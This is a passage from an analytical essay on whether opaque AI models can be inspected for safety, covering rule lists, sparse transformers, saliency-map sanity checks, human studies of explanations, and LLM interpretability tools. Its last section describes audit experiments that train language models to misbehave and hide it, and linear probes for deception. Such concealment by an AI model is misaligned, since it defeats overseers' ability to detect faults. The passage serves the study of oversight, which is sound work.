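These results only partly support failing a network because nobody can inspect it. Proof becomes harder as networks grow, but the difficulty also depends on the network's design and the property to be proved, and for frontier models there is no agreed property to prove. A reviewer of a large language model therefore lacks the kind of proof available for a small aircraft controller. The separation theorem adds a reason to inspect a network's internals, since some faults do not show up in the test data.

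The limits of testing, by contrast, apply to every system. A 20-line program that shuts down a reactor would also need to run for 342,000 years without a failure to demonstrate a failure rate as low as one per billion hours. Its advantage is that engineers can read it and perhaps prove that it does what they intended. If reviewers failed large networks solely because nobody can demonstrate such a low failure rate by testing, they would have to fail this program and most other safety-critical software as well. Where one serious error in 1,000 cases is acceptable, 3,000 representative cases without a serious error are enough, even if nobody understands the network.

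## Whether an interpretable model could do the same job

Engineers can read a 20-line shutdown program, but that doesn't help a reviewer if no readable program can do the job in question. Rudin's proposed mandate allows for this, since it would bar an opaque model only where an interpretable one performs equally well. How often an interpretable model does depends mostly on the kind of data.

### How readable models reach an answer

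Suppose a court wants to know whether police are likely to arrest a 19-year-old man again after his release. He has no earlier arrests on his record. One of Rudin's examples of an interpretable model is a rule list, which a clerk could apply from the top, stopping at the first line that fits:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
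3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Line 1 fits, so the model predicts an arrest from the man's age and sex alone, despite his clean record. A judge might well find that basis unacceptable, but can at least see it in seconds.

The list looks like something a person jotted down, but an algorithm called CORELS learned it from court data in Broward County, Florida. CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

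(share of training cases the list gets wrong) + *λ* × (number of rules)

Here *λ* is the penalty for each extra rule. If *λ* is 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only when it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Trying every possible list could take impractically long, but CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to find the best one for these data in under a minute.

A scoring system adds up points instead. In another of Rudin's examples, which predicts arrest within three years, a person gets one point for being 18 to 24, one for having at least two prior arrests, another for a longer record, and one for any arrest under a local ordinance. Anyone aged 40 or over loses a point. The 19-year-old scores 1, which the model's table converts into a risk of 50%. The values in the table follow the formula

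risk = 1 / (1 + exp(1 − score))

so each point multiplies the odds of an arrest by about 2.7. A 45-year-old with a clean record scores −1 and has a risk of 11.9%.

An additive model works in the same way but replaces the points with curves:

*f*(*x*) = *β*₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

Each *f* is a curve for one input, such as age, and *β*₀ is a fixed starting value. Anyone can plot the age curve and read off how much being 70 adds to the total. The curves can take any shape, but the effect of one input can't depend on another unless the designer adds a term for that pair.

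### Where readable models keep up

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), which Rudin co-wrote, compares CORELS with COMPAS, the secret commercial score, on the Florida data. Over ten rounds of testing on cases held back from training, CORELS's rule lists predicted rearrest within two years with 66.5% accuracy, and COMPAS with 66.0%. The results varied by almost two percentage points from round to round, so the half-point difference isn't meaningful. Although people can read the rule lists, they wrongly predicted rearrest much more often for black defendants than for white ones, as COMPAS did.

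The comparison is a good reason not to buy COMPAS, but it is weaker evidence about neural networks, because COMPAS isn't one. Rudin also cites studies in which standard machine-learning methods and interpretable ones were about equally accurate at predicting rearrest. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from reading the results, finding mistakes in the data and trying again, and the most accurate models the team found were simple ones.

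Models with fewer inputs are also less prone to clerical error. If clerks mistype 1% of the roughly 130 answers that COMPAS needs about each defendant, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. For a model that needs only three answers, it is about 3%.

The pneumonia study is a better test because it did involve a neural network. In the 1990s the network scored 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 means ranking every patient who died as higher risk than every patient who lived. Logistic regression, a readable weighted sum of the inputs, scored 0.77. Researchers discovered the asthma problem when a separate rule-learning program, trained on the same kind of records, produced a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to pneumonia with an additive model that included some pairs of inputs. It scored about 0.86, slightly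 better than a random forest, an opaque method that combines the votes of many decision trees. The additive model made the same mistake about asthma, but a doctor could see the asthma term and correct it without changing the rest of the model.

These results fit Rudin's claim that there is often no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability when the data consist of meaningful, named facts. She admits that interpretable models can take more work to build. In *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which she co-wrote, Rudin complains that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model. If that is true, a neural network may lack an interpretable alternative only because nobody has tried to build one.

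### Several readings of the same data

Someone can read a model without knowing why its patterns hold. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) shows that additive models can predict almost equally well while supporting conflicting explanations of the same data.

Adding 5 to every value of one curve and subtracting 5 from another leaves every prediction unchanged, but designers can remove this ambiguity by fixing each curve's average at zero. Correlated inputs are a harder problem. In one example, the outcome depends directly on three inputs, *X*₁, *X*₅ and *X*₆, and *X*₅ is roughly the square of a fourth input, *X*₃. An additive model that used the three true causes had a typical error of 0.528. When the researchers replaced *X*₅ with *X*₃, the error was 0.539. That gap is about the size of the variation between training runs, and random noise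 in the outcome would keep even a perfect model's error near 0.5. Someone who saw only the second model might mistake *X*₃ for a direct cause.

This could undermine the repair in the pneumonia case. If the hospital's records also listed inhaler prescriptions, an additive model might attribute some of the asthma patients' low death rate to their inhalers. A doctor who corrected only the asthma curve would leave part of the error in place. But the doctor could still calculate exactly what the corrected model would predict for any patient, which nobody can do by reading a large neural network. Zhang and colleagues recommend giving experts several equally accurate models to compare, and being cautious about calling any one of them suitable for safety-critical use. Even then, readability alone doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice the fault.

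### Images, speech and language

Rule lists work on court records because every column already means something to people. A photograph, however, is a grid of brightness values. Anyone could follow a rule such as "if pixel 412 is dark, predict a tumour", but it would be useless because moving the camera slightly puts a different part of the scene at pixel 412. Speech has the same problem because a recording is a series of pressure readings.

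A concept bottleneck model tries to avoid this problem by splitting the task. A neural network converts the image into named attributes, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and a simple final step predicts the species from those attributes. When Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020, it identified about 80% of bird photographs correctly, compared with about 82.5% for an ordinary network. On knee X-rays it did at least as well as the ordinary network. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) still describes a loss of accuracy as common. Some designers recover the accuracy by adding unnamed units that bypass the attributes, but these units make part of the prediction opaque again.

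Even without a bypass, the attributes can mislead. *Uncertainty-Aware Information Pursuit for Interpretable and Reliable Medical Image Analysis* (2025) explains that their values can carry extra information unrelated to their names. *Context-Aware Interpretable Representations for Retrieval and Graph Convolutional Network Classification* (2026) points out another limit, which is that people have no words for some visual differences. Prototype models avoid words by matching parts of an image to stored examples. In both designs, though, a neural network still turns the pixels into the input for the readable step. A doctor can see that a model has scored a tumour's border as irregular, and can overrule it, but can't follow how the network arrived at the score.

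Classic interpretable models compete even less well with neural networks on open-ended language tasks. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes these models as insufficient for complex language tasks. Researchers have therefore started training neural networks that are easier to interpret.

One such network is Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, report that it can trace its output to parts of the prompt, to concepts that people understand, and to training data. They also say it is competitive with open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. These are the developer's own claims, and open models are a much lower standard than frontier models. A commenter in a forum thread on *Steerling-8B* objected that training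 a model to match labelled concepts might make it look readable even if the concepts had no effect on what it wrote. Guide Labs says in *Steerling-8B* (2026) that users can change the output by strengthening or suppressing individual concepts. If independent tests confirm this, the concepts must have some effect, though they might still leave out much of what determines the answer.

### A language model with most of its connections removed

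In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried a more drastic approach. An ordinary network can spread one concept over many units that also respond to unrelated things. The researchers reasoned that a network with very few connections would have to keep its concepts separate.

After every training step, the software sets all but the largest parameters in each part of the network to zero. The network starts with all its connections, and the software removes more of them over roughly the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one parameter in 1,000 remains nonzero.

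The models learned to predict Python code, and the researchers tested them on 20 small tasks, each a choice between two continuations. For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest group of units that could still do it with every other unit frozen at its average value. These groups, called circuits, were about 16 times smaller than those found in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error.

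One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, closes quoted text with the right quotation mark. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another gives a positive number for a double mark and a negative number for a single one. A later part of the network finds the opening mark and copies its type forward to choose the closing mark. The researchers spent about a day working out each circuit they studied in detail.

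Another circuit determines how many brackets to close at the end of a list. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realised that a very long list would dilute this average, and when they tried one, the model closed too few brackets. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. This is good evidence that inspecting a model's circuits can uncover failures people would not otherwise have thought to test for, although a tester who happened to try long lists would also have found this one.

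A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary model of similar ability, both to train and to run. If computing for an ordinary training run cost $10 million, the sparse version would cost $1 billion to $10 billion. Part of the reason is that AI chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, which a sparse model's scattered connections don't form. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on solid blocks but only about 60 trillion otherwise. Better software could reduce the computing power needed, but Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as ordinary ones or to match the most capable models. They hope to build readable models up to the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

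Removing more connections made the models easier to read but worse at predicting code. Enlarging a model while keeping the number of nonzero parameters fixed improved both readability and prediction, so the larger models were less opaque in this case. The method has not yet worked well beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still lists this as a problem.

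A small circuit may also misrepresent the model. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the experiment on models trained on simple stories and again found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. But the search also found a circuit for a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. About 30 units did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the sensible task of choosing "she" or "he". On a type of sentence not used in the search, the full model chose the right pronoun 81% of the time, but many of the extracted circuits were wrong nearly every time, so a reviewer who relied on one of them would have misjudged the model.

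Drori blames the search method and draws no conclusion about sparse training. The search also set unused units to zero, whereas OpenAI's team set them to their average values. Drori thinks using averages might have given larger but more faithful circuits.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided the search by studying one parameter at a time. They switched off each parameter, had a language model write a rule describing where this changed the predictions, and tested the rule on new text. Of the nonzero parameters they sampled, 15% had a reliable rule in OpenAI's sparse model, compared with 9.6% in another sparse model and only 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones. Sparse training helps, but most of the nonzero parameters it leaves still have no short explanation.

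A variant that needs less computation keeps all the connections and limits how many units can be active at once. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small model on children's stories with 8,192 units in the main part of each layer, of which only 8 could be active at a time. They gave another language model a description of what a unit responds to and asked it to pick out the texts that would activate the unit. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for units in an ordinary network that predicted the stories equally well and 50% for guessing. The ordinary network needed only an eighth as many units. The researchers calculate that going from 64 active units to 8 requires layers only about 2.3 times as wide for the same performance. They see this as a possible route to large readable models, though so far the calculation is based only on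 models that write children's stories.

### Whether opacity was avoidable

Yudkowsky and others have often complained that modern AI consists of "giant inscrutable matrices" (large grids of parameters) and have suggested looking for a more readable design. In a 2023 forum essay, *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn replied that a much more readable route to general intelligence probably doesn't exist.

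Every general intelligence we know of consists of a huge number of simple connected units. Evolution produced this design in animals that are only distantly related, and within a few years neural networks overtook specialised vision and translation programs that engineers had spent decades writing. 1a3orn argues that matrices are the easiest design of this kind to study, because a researcher can copy a network and read every number in it, which nobody can do with a brain. 1a3orn also attributes most of the difficulty to subject matter, because a model that predicts all human writing as well as GPT-4 must contain an understanding of most of the world, which would be hard to interpret in any design.

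In 2025 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes asked whether opacity had always been inevitable. Nobody could type in every fact an intelligent machine needs, such as that tyres are usually black, so programmers would have to write an algorithm that learned facts for itself. That algorithm might be short and clear, as GPT-3's training algorithm was, but what GPT-3 learned was still opaque.

People who think opacity was inevitable can point to Cyc, a project that has tried since 1984 to write down common sense as logical rules and has never rivalled modern language models. They also cite DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg's proof that a program must be complex to learn to predict very complex sequences. But a complex program needn't be opaque, as the tax authority's million lines of rules show.

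Those who think the opacity was avoidable compare AI with secure software. Engineers who want to prove that a program is safe write it in a way that makes the proof possible, because proving things about an arbitrary program can be hopeless even if it is tiny. For example, a program can start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it if it is even, or triple it and add one if it is odd. Every starting number anyone has tried has led to 1, but nobody has proved that all of them do. On this view, developers should use only methods that never produce such puzzles. A related answer is that people needn't be able to read what a system knows, as long as they can see which part holds its beliefs, how it updates them and what goals it pursues. A reviewer could then check the system's goals without being able to follow its knowledge. This would answer Byrnes's point about tyres, but nobody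 has built such a system with abilities close to those of current language models.

The sparse models, some of the best evidence on this question, count against the strongest form of 1a3orn's argument. They predicted the same kind of text as well as ordinary networks did but were much easier to interpret, so the subject matter can't account for all of the difficulty of interpreting ordinary networks. 1a3orn did allow that current systems are probably less readable than they could be. The sparse models' drawbacks support the more modest claim that nobody has a competitive readable alternative today. Even if no such alternative is possible, that is no reason to approve an opaque system, because, as 1a3orn says, it doesn't make the matrices any easier to interpret.

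### Where Rudin's mandate would apply

A reviewer could enforce Rudin's mandate now for systems that use a table of named variables to predict outcomes such as rearrest or death from pneumonia. Rule lists and additive models have matched opaque models on both tasks, so a black box would add little accuracy. For medical images, the reviewer would have to decide whether a model that is two or three percentage points less accurate performs equally well, and whether a model counts as interpretable if only its last step is.

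The mandate has no effect on frontier language models, because no interpretable model performs as well. Under the stricter wording in the 2021 survey that Rudin co-wrote, every frontier model would fail, because the arguments that opacity is inevitable fall well short of the proof developers would need. Reviewers who found that too harsh but still wanted to count opacity against a frontier model would have to compare it with something less capable, such as last year's model, or with not deploying one.

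## Whether transparency helps people catch errors, and what they would trade for it

A readable model makes people safer only if a reader notices what is wrong with it. Any doctor could see the asthma term in Caruana's additive model, but one still had to look at it and realise it was dangerous. Researchers have tested how well people spot such errors, both with simple models and with post-hoc explanations of opaque ones.

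### How much calculation a person can follow

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people to work through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a very small neural network by hand, which required only arithmetic. Participants followed each model step by step on made-up numbers until they reached a yes or a no. The researchers then changed one number slightly and asked for the new answer. For the regression and the network, participants could see their earlier working but had no blanks in which to redo it. Guessing would give the right answer half the time.

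The results below are for the 930 people who passed a simple addition check and said they had really tried.

| Model | Traced correctly | Correct after a small change | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

On the second task, people did no better with the neural network than they might have done by guessing, even though it had at most five inputs and one page of calculations per layer. Some participants spent more than 30 minutes tracing it. If everyone who couldn't trace the network guessed, the 60% in the first column means that only about 20% traced it.

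Slack and colleagues also counted the operations that each calculation required. Each branch of a decision tree takes three operations, because the reader looks up a number, checks whether the path ends there, and makes a comparison. They tentatively suggest that people struggle with models that need more than about 100 operations. But the only models of that size in the study were neural networks, so the results can't separate the effect of the number of operations from that of the type of model. Decision trees were the only type for which accuracy clearly fell as the number of operations rose.

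The figure of 100 operations would make a poor regulatory threshold for inscrutability. The small digit reader from the first section needs almost 24,000 multiplications for a single image, so almost every useful network would fail. A credit score that adds up 200 named facts with published weights would also fail, although a reviewer could find any of those weights in seconds. Yet the three-line program that opens a dam at the wrong water level would pass. The count can also vary with the input, since one of the study's example trees takes 17 operations for one input and 32 for another.

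Raising the limit wouldn't solve the problem, because the count measures only how much work it takes to run a calculation by hand. A reviewer can use it to tell when checking by hand will be unreliable, but not to decide whether a system is too opaque to approve.

### Seeing the formula and missing the mistake

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested error detection more directly, in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that added up weighted facts, such as floor area. Some people could see the weights and others saw only the predicted price. The model used two facts for some participants and eight for others, but the researchers chose apartments where both versions almost always gave the same rounded price. Any difference in behaviour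 therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-fact model were the best at predicting its output. On ordinary apartments, they didn't follow the model's predictions any more closely than other participants did, though doing so would have improved their own estimates because the model was more accurate than they were.

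The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms raised the price by $700,000. People who were shown this weight corrected the price less than people who weren't. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.003), and the researchers found it again when they repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, they found no significant difference in how far people moved away from the model's price.

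Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers had distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, about 1,000 participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and transparency was no longer a disadvantage. In the fourth, with 800 people, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who could see the weights again did worse at correcting the model when there was no warning, but did about as well as the others when there was one.

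A designer can therefore avoid the harm fairly easily. But none of the four experiments showed that seeing the formula made people better at correcting its mistakes, even though the formula was about as simple as a useful model can be. The participants were members of the public doing a short online task, and the researchers caution that doctors or data scientists might behave differently.

### Clinicians and explanations of biased models

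Clinicians did take part in a later trial of post-hoc explanations. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. They assessed two patients without AI and then six with AI predictions, three of which came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half also saw an image showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model.

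Working alone, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 with them. The explanations therefore recovered about two points of the loss, with a 95% confidence interval of −2.7 to 7.2 points. Explanations may help a little, but even a 7.2-point benefit would be well below the 11.3-point loss.

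At these rates, a model without explanations would lower clinicians' overall accuracy once about a fifth of its predictions were biased in this way. With explanations, the threshold would be about a third, though the difference may be due to chance.

The researchers had made the flaws in the explanations easy to spot. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations pointed to irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80. Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice this and stop relying on the model, but "this was surprisingly not the case". The drop in accuracy came mainly from clinicians diagnosing conditions that the patients didn't have. The study was an online survey, and its participants were younger than the average clinician, but working on a busy ward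 doesn't seem likely to make it easier to examine a heat map carefully.

### Whether the picture describes the network

In Jabbour's trial the explanations did reveal the fault. A reviewer can't assume this of every explanation. A common kind, the saliency map, colours each pixel of an image according to how much it affects the output. For a model with only two inputs,

*f*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

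the explanation is just the pair of weights (*w*₁, *w*₂), since these give the effect of a small change in each input. If the weights change, the explanation has to change too.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo and colleagues, tests whether a saliency map reflects what a network has learned. In the first test, the tester replaces a trained network's parameters with random numbers, all at once or layer by layer, and redraws the map. This erases what the network had learned, so a map that doesn't change can't have been describing it. In the second, the tester retrains the network on the same images with shuffled labels and checks whether the map changes. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), Adebayo and colleagues found that maps from two established methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, did not depend on the network's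 parameters or its training data. Both methods had performed well on other measures of explanation quality. A doctor looking at such a map might see a neatly outlined lung and learn nothing about why the network predicted pneumonia.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) criticizes these tests, showing that the result of the first one depends on the task. Its experiments used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the right label. Guided backpropagation passed the test on these images because it highlighted the correct object and its maps looked different from those of a random network. This is a fair reason not to discard the method over one failed test. But the paper also concedes that researchers generally don't know what a correct map would look like. They knew in these experiments because they had built the images themselves, which nobody can do for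 a real patient's X-ray.

### Other trials of explanations

Most of the other clinical evidence also suggests that adding an explanation to an AI prediction does little more to help clinicians. In one experiment, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% when they also had a saliency map, but the last increase was not statistically significant. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, the systematic review that describes this experiment, rated only eight of the studies it covered (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. Another review, *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, found that clinicians' performance depended more consistently on whether the AI was right, and on their prior attitude to AI, than on whether the AI gave an explanation.

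Some results suggest that explanations do help. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* cites a study in which researchers varied whether the advice was correct. Clinicians who saw explanations were better overall at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, members of the public interpreted radiology reports. When both the person and the AI had been wrong, seeing the explanation for the AI's wrong answer moved people towards the right one. The explanation may have prompted them to think again, which resembles the benefit of the warning in the apartment experiment.

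Other favourable results don't measure whether people catch errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the researchers tested only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. Anything that made people trust the advice more would have improved their scores. The same explanation might have made them worse on cases where the advice was wrong, which matter most to a safety reviewer.

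Explanations seem to help sometimes, depending on their design and the task. But the trial that most directly tested whether clinicians could use explanations to avoid being misled by a faulty model found no clear benefit, so a reviewer would need evidence about the particular explanation before relying on it.

### What people say they would accept

People may want explanations even if they can't use them to find faults. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two citizens' juries held in February 2019, one in Manchester and one in Coventry. Each had 18 members, chosen to resemble the English population, who spent five days hearing expert witnesses and debating. The jurors chose between three systems for each of four uses. The first explained its decisions fully but was less accurate than a human expert. The second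 was as accurate as an expert and gave a partial explanation. The third, based on deep learning, was more accurate than an expert but gave no explanation. The table shows how the 36 jurors voted.

| Use | Full explanation, below human accuracy | Partial explanation, human accuracy | No explanation, above human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donor kidneys | 1 | 2 | 33 |
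| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

For the medical uses, jurors thought mainly about saving lives and not wasting organs. One group said of the kidneys, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won." In recruitment, they doubted there was a single best candidate, so accuracy seemed less important, and they wanted rejected applicants to learn how to improve. In criminal justice, they worried about biased data and wanted offenders to be able to discuss the decision. One juror doubted that AI could discern "something as abstract as potential to reoffend".

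Part of the contrast may come from how the organisers ran the juries. The witnesses in the medical cases included a patient waiting for a kidney, while the other cases had witnesses who would use the systems, such as recruiters. The juries also disagreed about recruitment. In Coventry, 14 of the 18 jurors chose the middle system, while the Manchester jurors split evenly between all three. The organisers also imposed the trade-off by assigning each system its accuracy. In criminal justice, where CORELS's short rule lists predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS did, a court might not have to give up accuracy to get an explanation.

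Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that a law entitling people to an explanation of every AI decision might go against what those people want, and recommend different rules for different fields. Their conclusion counts against the House of Lords committee's broad demand for explanations.

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. Representative samples in the two countries rated the importance of being able to understand an AI's decisions at about 3.7 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5, and gave higher ratings when more was at stake. In another study, the average stayed above 3.7 whether the AI was right 60% or 90% of the time.

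The researchers then gave people a slider with a completely accurate but unexplainable AI at one end and a completely explainable but inaccurate one at the other. On average, people leaned towards accuracy, and slightly more so when the stakes were high or the resource, such as a vaccine, was scarce. They were therefore most willing to give up explanations in the situations where they had rated them most important. The effect of the stakes was very small in the largest sample, of 1,344 Americans, and the instructions defined accuracy as making fewer mistakes, which may have biased the answers.

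Parole decisions, which had one of the highest ratings for interpretability, were not among the five uses in the slider studies. The surveys therefore don't contradict the British jurors who preferred explanations in criminal justice.

### Why preferences cannot settle safety

The juries and surveys are evidence about legitimacy, meaning whether people would accept a decision as properly made. Public bodies have good reason to care about this, because a court that sentences people using a score they regard as arbitrary has a problem even if the score is accurate.

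The jurors could weigh only the facts they received, so their votes are not evidence about whether a system is safe. The organisers told them how accurate each system was, and they reasonably took this as given. They therefore knew something about *H*(known) but had no estimate of *H*(hidden). A juror who chose the deep-learning system for strokes was assuming that it would be as accurate in use as the organisers said. Supporters of a bar on opaque systems dispute that assumption, and a vote can't resolve the dispute. The jurors' wish for explanations in criminal justice also doesn't show that explanations would lead to fewer wrong decisions.

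Nussberger and colleagues see a danger in the public's willingness to put accuracy first. They borrow the term "intellectual debt" from the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, who uses it for answers that people rely on without knowing why they work. A doctor can prescribe a drug that works for unknown reasons, but may not foresee that it is dangerous when taken with another. Hospitals could face a similar problem if one opaque system diagnosed patients and another used the diagnoses to ration treatment. Testing each system separately might not reveal how they fail when used together.

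### Who would use the explanation

A rule that requires explanations can be worthwhile even if the people who receive them rarely spot a faulty model. A defendant who learns which facts produced a score can point out that one of them is wrong, and investigators can examine the explanation after an accident. Such benefits can justify a legal duty to explain. The rule does much less for safety, and it could even do harm if a reviewer approved a doubtful diagnostic system expecting doctors to see the heat map and overrule its mistakes, which the clinicians in Jabbour's study mostly failed to do.

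Supporters of inspection can reply that safety reviewers are specialists with time and tools, and that their job is to look for faults. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' own work supports this reply. The researchers designed the apartment with three bathrooms after reading the model's weights and seeing that it greatly overvalued extra bathrooms. They say this would have been harder with a black box. The same weights did not help their participants, who were trying to estimate a price rather than find the model's faults.

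Specialists can also look at many cases together. The clinicians in Jabbour's study each saw only three biased predictions, which gave them little chance to recognise a pattern. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* suggests comparing the features that most influenced a model's correct predictions with those behind its errors, and checking whether features such as age or race have a disproportionate effect. It also warns that the same features may drive both, in which case the comparison won't isolate the cause of the errors.

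This reply makes the user studies weak evidence against expert inspection, but it doesn't show that expert inspection works. The known successes, including the asthma rule and the apartment weights, come from researchers who found something and wrote about it. People who inspected a model and missed its worst fault would have had nothing to report. Measuring how much specialists miss requires planting faults in a model and counting how many the specialists find with and without access to its internals. Researchers have begun to do this with language models.

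## Experiments that look inside large language models

To measure how much specialists miss, researchers train a language model to misbehave in a particular way, often train it to hide the misbehavior, and then have other people or programs try to work out what is wrong. These experiments are the most direct test so far of the premise that nobody can inspect a large neural network well enough to find its hazards.

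### Turning activity into concepts

When a language model processes a text, each of its units produces a number called an activation. An auditor with black-box access sees only the model's inputs and outputs, while one with white-box access also sees its parameters and activations. For each token, the model keeps a long list of activations, *h*, which every layer reads and adds to. Interpretability tools are meant to translate this list into concepts a person can name.

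The simplest tool is a linear probe. To look for deception, a researcher collects some texts in which the model is honest and others in which it is deceptive, records *h* for each, and finds the weights that best separate the two groups. For a new text, the probe then calculates

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*)))

Suppose there are only two activations, 2 and −1, with weights of 1.5 and 0.5, and *b* is −1. The sum is 1.5, which the probe converts to an 82% probability of deception. The formula works like the scoring system for rearrest, but with activations instead of prior arrests.

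A probe needs little computing power, but it can only detect what the researcher chose in advance to look for. It may also pick up information that the model encodes but doesn't use, as Gurnee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a target. It tries to separate concepts that share units, which seems to happen because the model represents more concepts than it has units. The autoencoder is a separate network that converts *h* into a much longer list of features, *f*, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds *h* from that list. In a common version, training minimises

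(error in rebuilding *h*)² + *λ* × (*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The second term discourages the autoencoder from using many features at once, much as CORELS discourages extra rules. A person or another language model then reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and gives the feature a label, such as "Texas". The label may be wrong, and the features don't account for the part of *h* that the autoencoder fails to rebuild.

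### Following a chain of steps

A list of active features doesn't show how the model gets from one to the next. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a method for this, which works on one prompt at a time:

1. Researchers train a replacement model, in which labelled features stand in for many of the original's units.
2. They run the prompt through it and add correction terms wherever its activations differ from the original's.
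3. Software calculates how strongly each active feature pushes later features and the output, and drops the weak links. The researchers group the remaining features by meaning and draw them as a graph.
4. The researchers return to the original model, suppress or swap some of the features, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method, using 30 million features, to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that the AI company Anthropic released in 2024. The model completed one prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". It might have memorised the answer or worked out the state first.

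The graph contained both routes. In one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to favour "Austin". The other linked Dallas directly to Austin.

When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. They ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features for California. When they replaced the Texas features with these in the original prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". They had explained an output and correctly predicted the effect of a change, which is a large part of inspecting a system.

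However, Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. An experienced reader usually needs one to two hours to understand a graph, before any checking, so 1,000 prompts would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours.

They also warn against using the method to declare a model safe. It sometimes catches a problem, but there is a significant chance that it will miss one, so if it finds none, reviewers should become only slightly less suspicious.

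### A list of unspoken words

In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues published a cheaper tool, the Jacobian lens. It lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a tiny change in *h* would alter the final layer's activations, at the same token and at later ones. They averaged the effects over 1,000 prompts, which left a single grid of numbers, *J*. The model already has a grid, *W*, that converts final-layer activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Apart from some rescaling, the lens calculates

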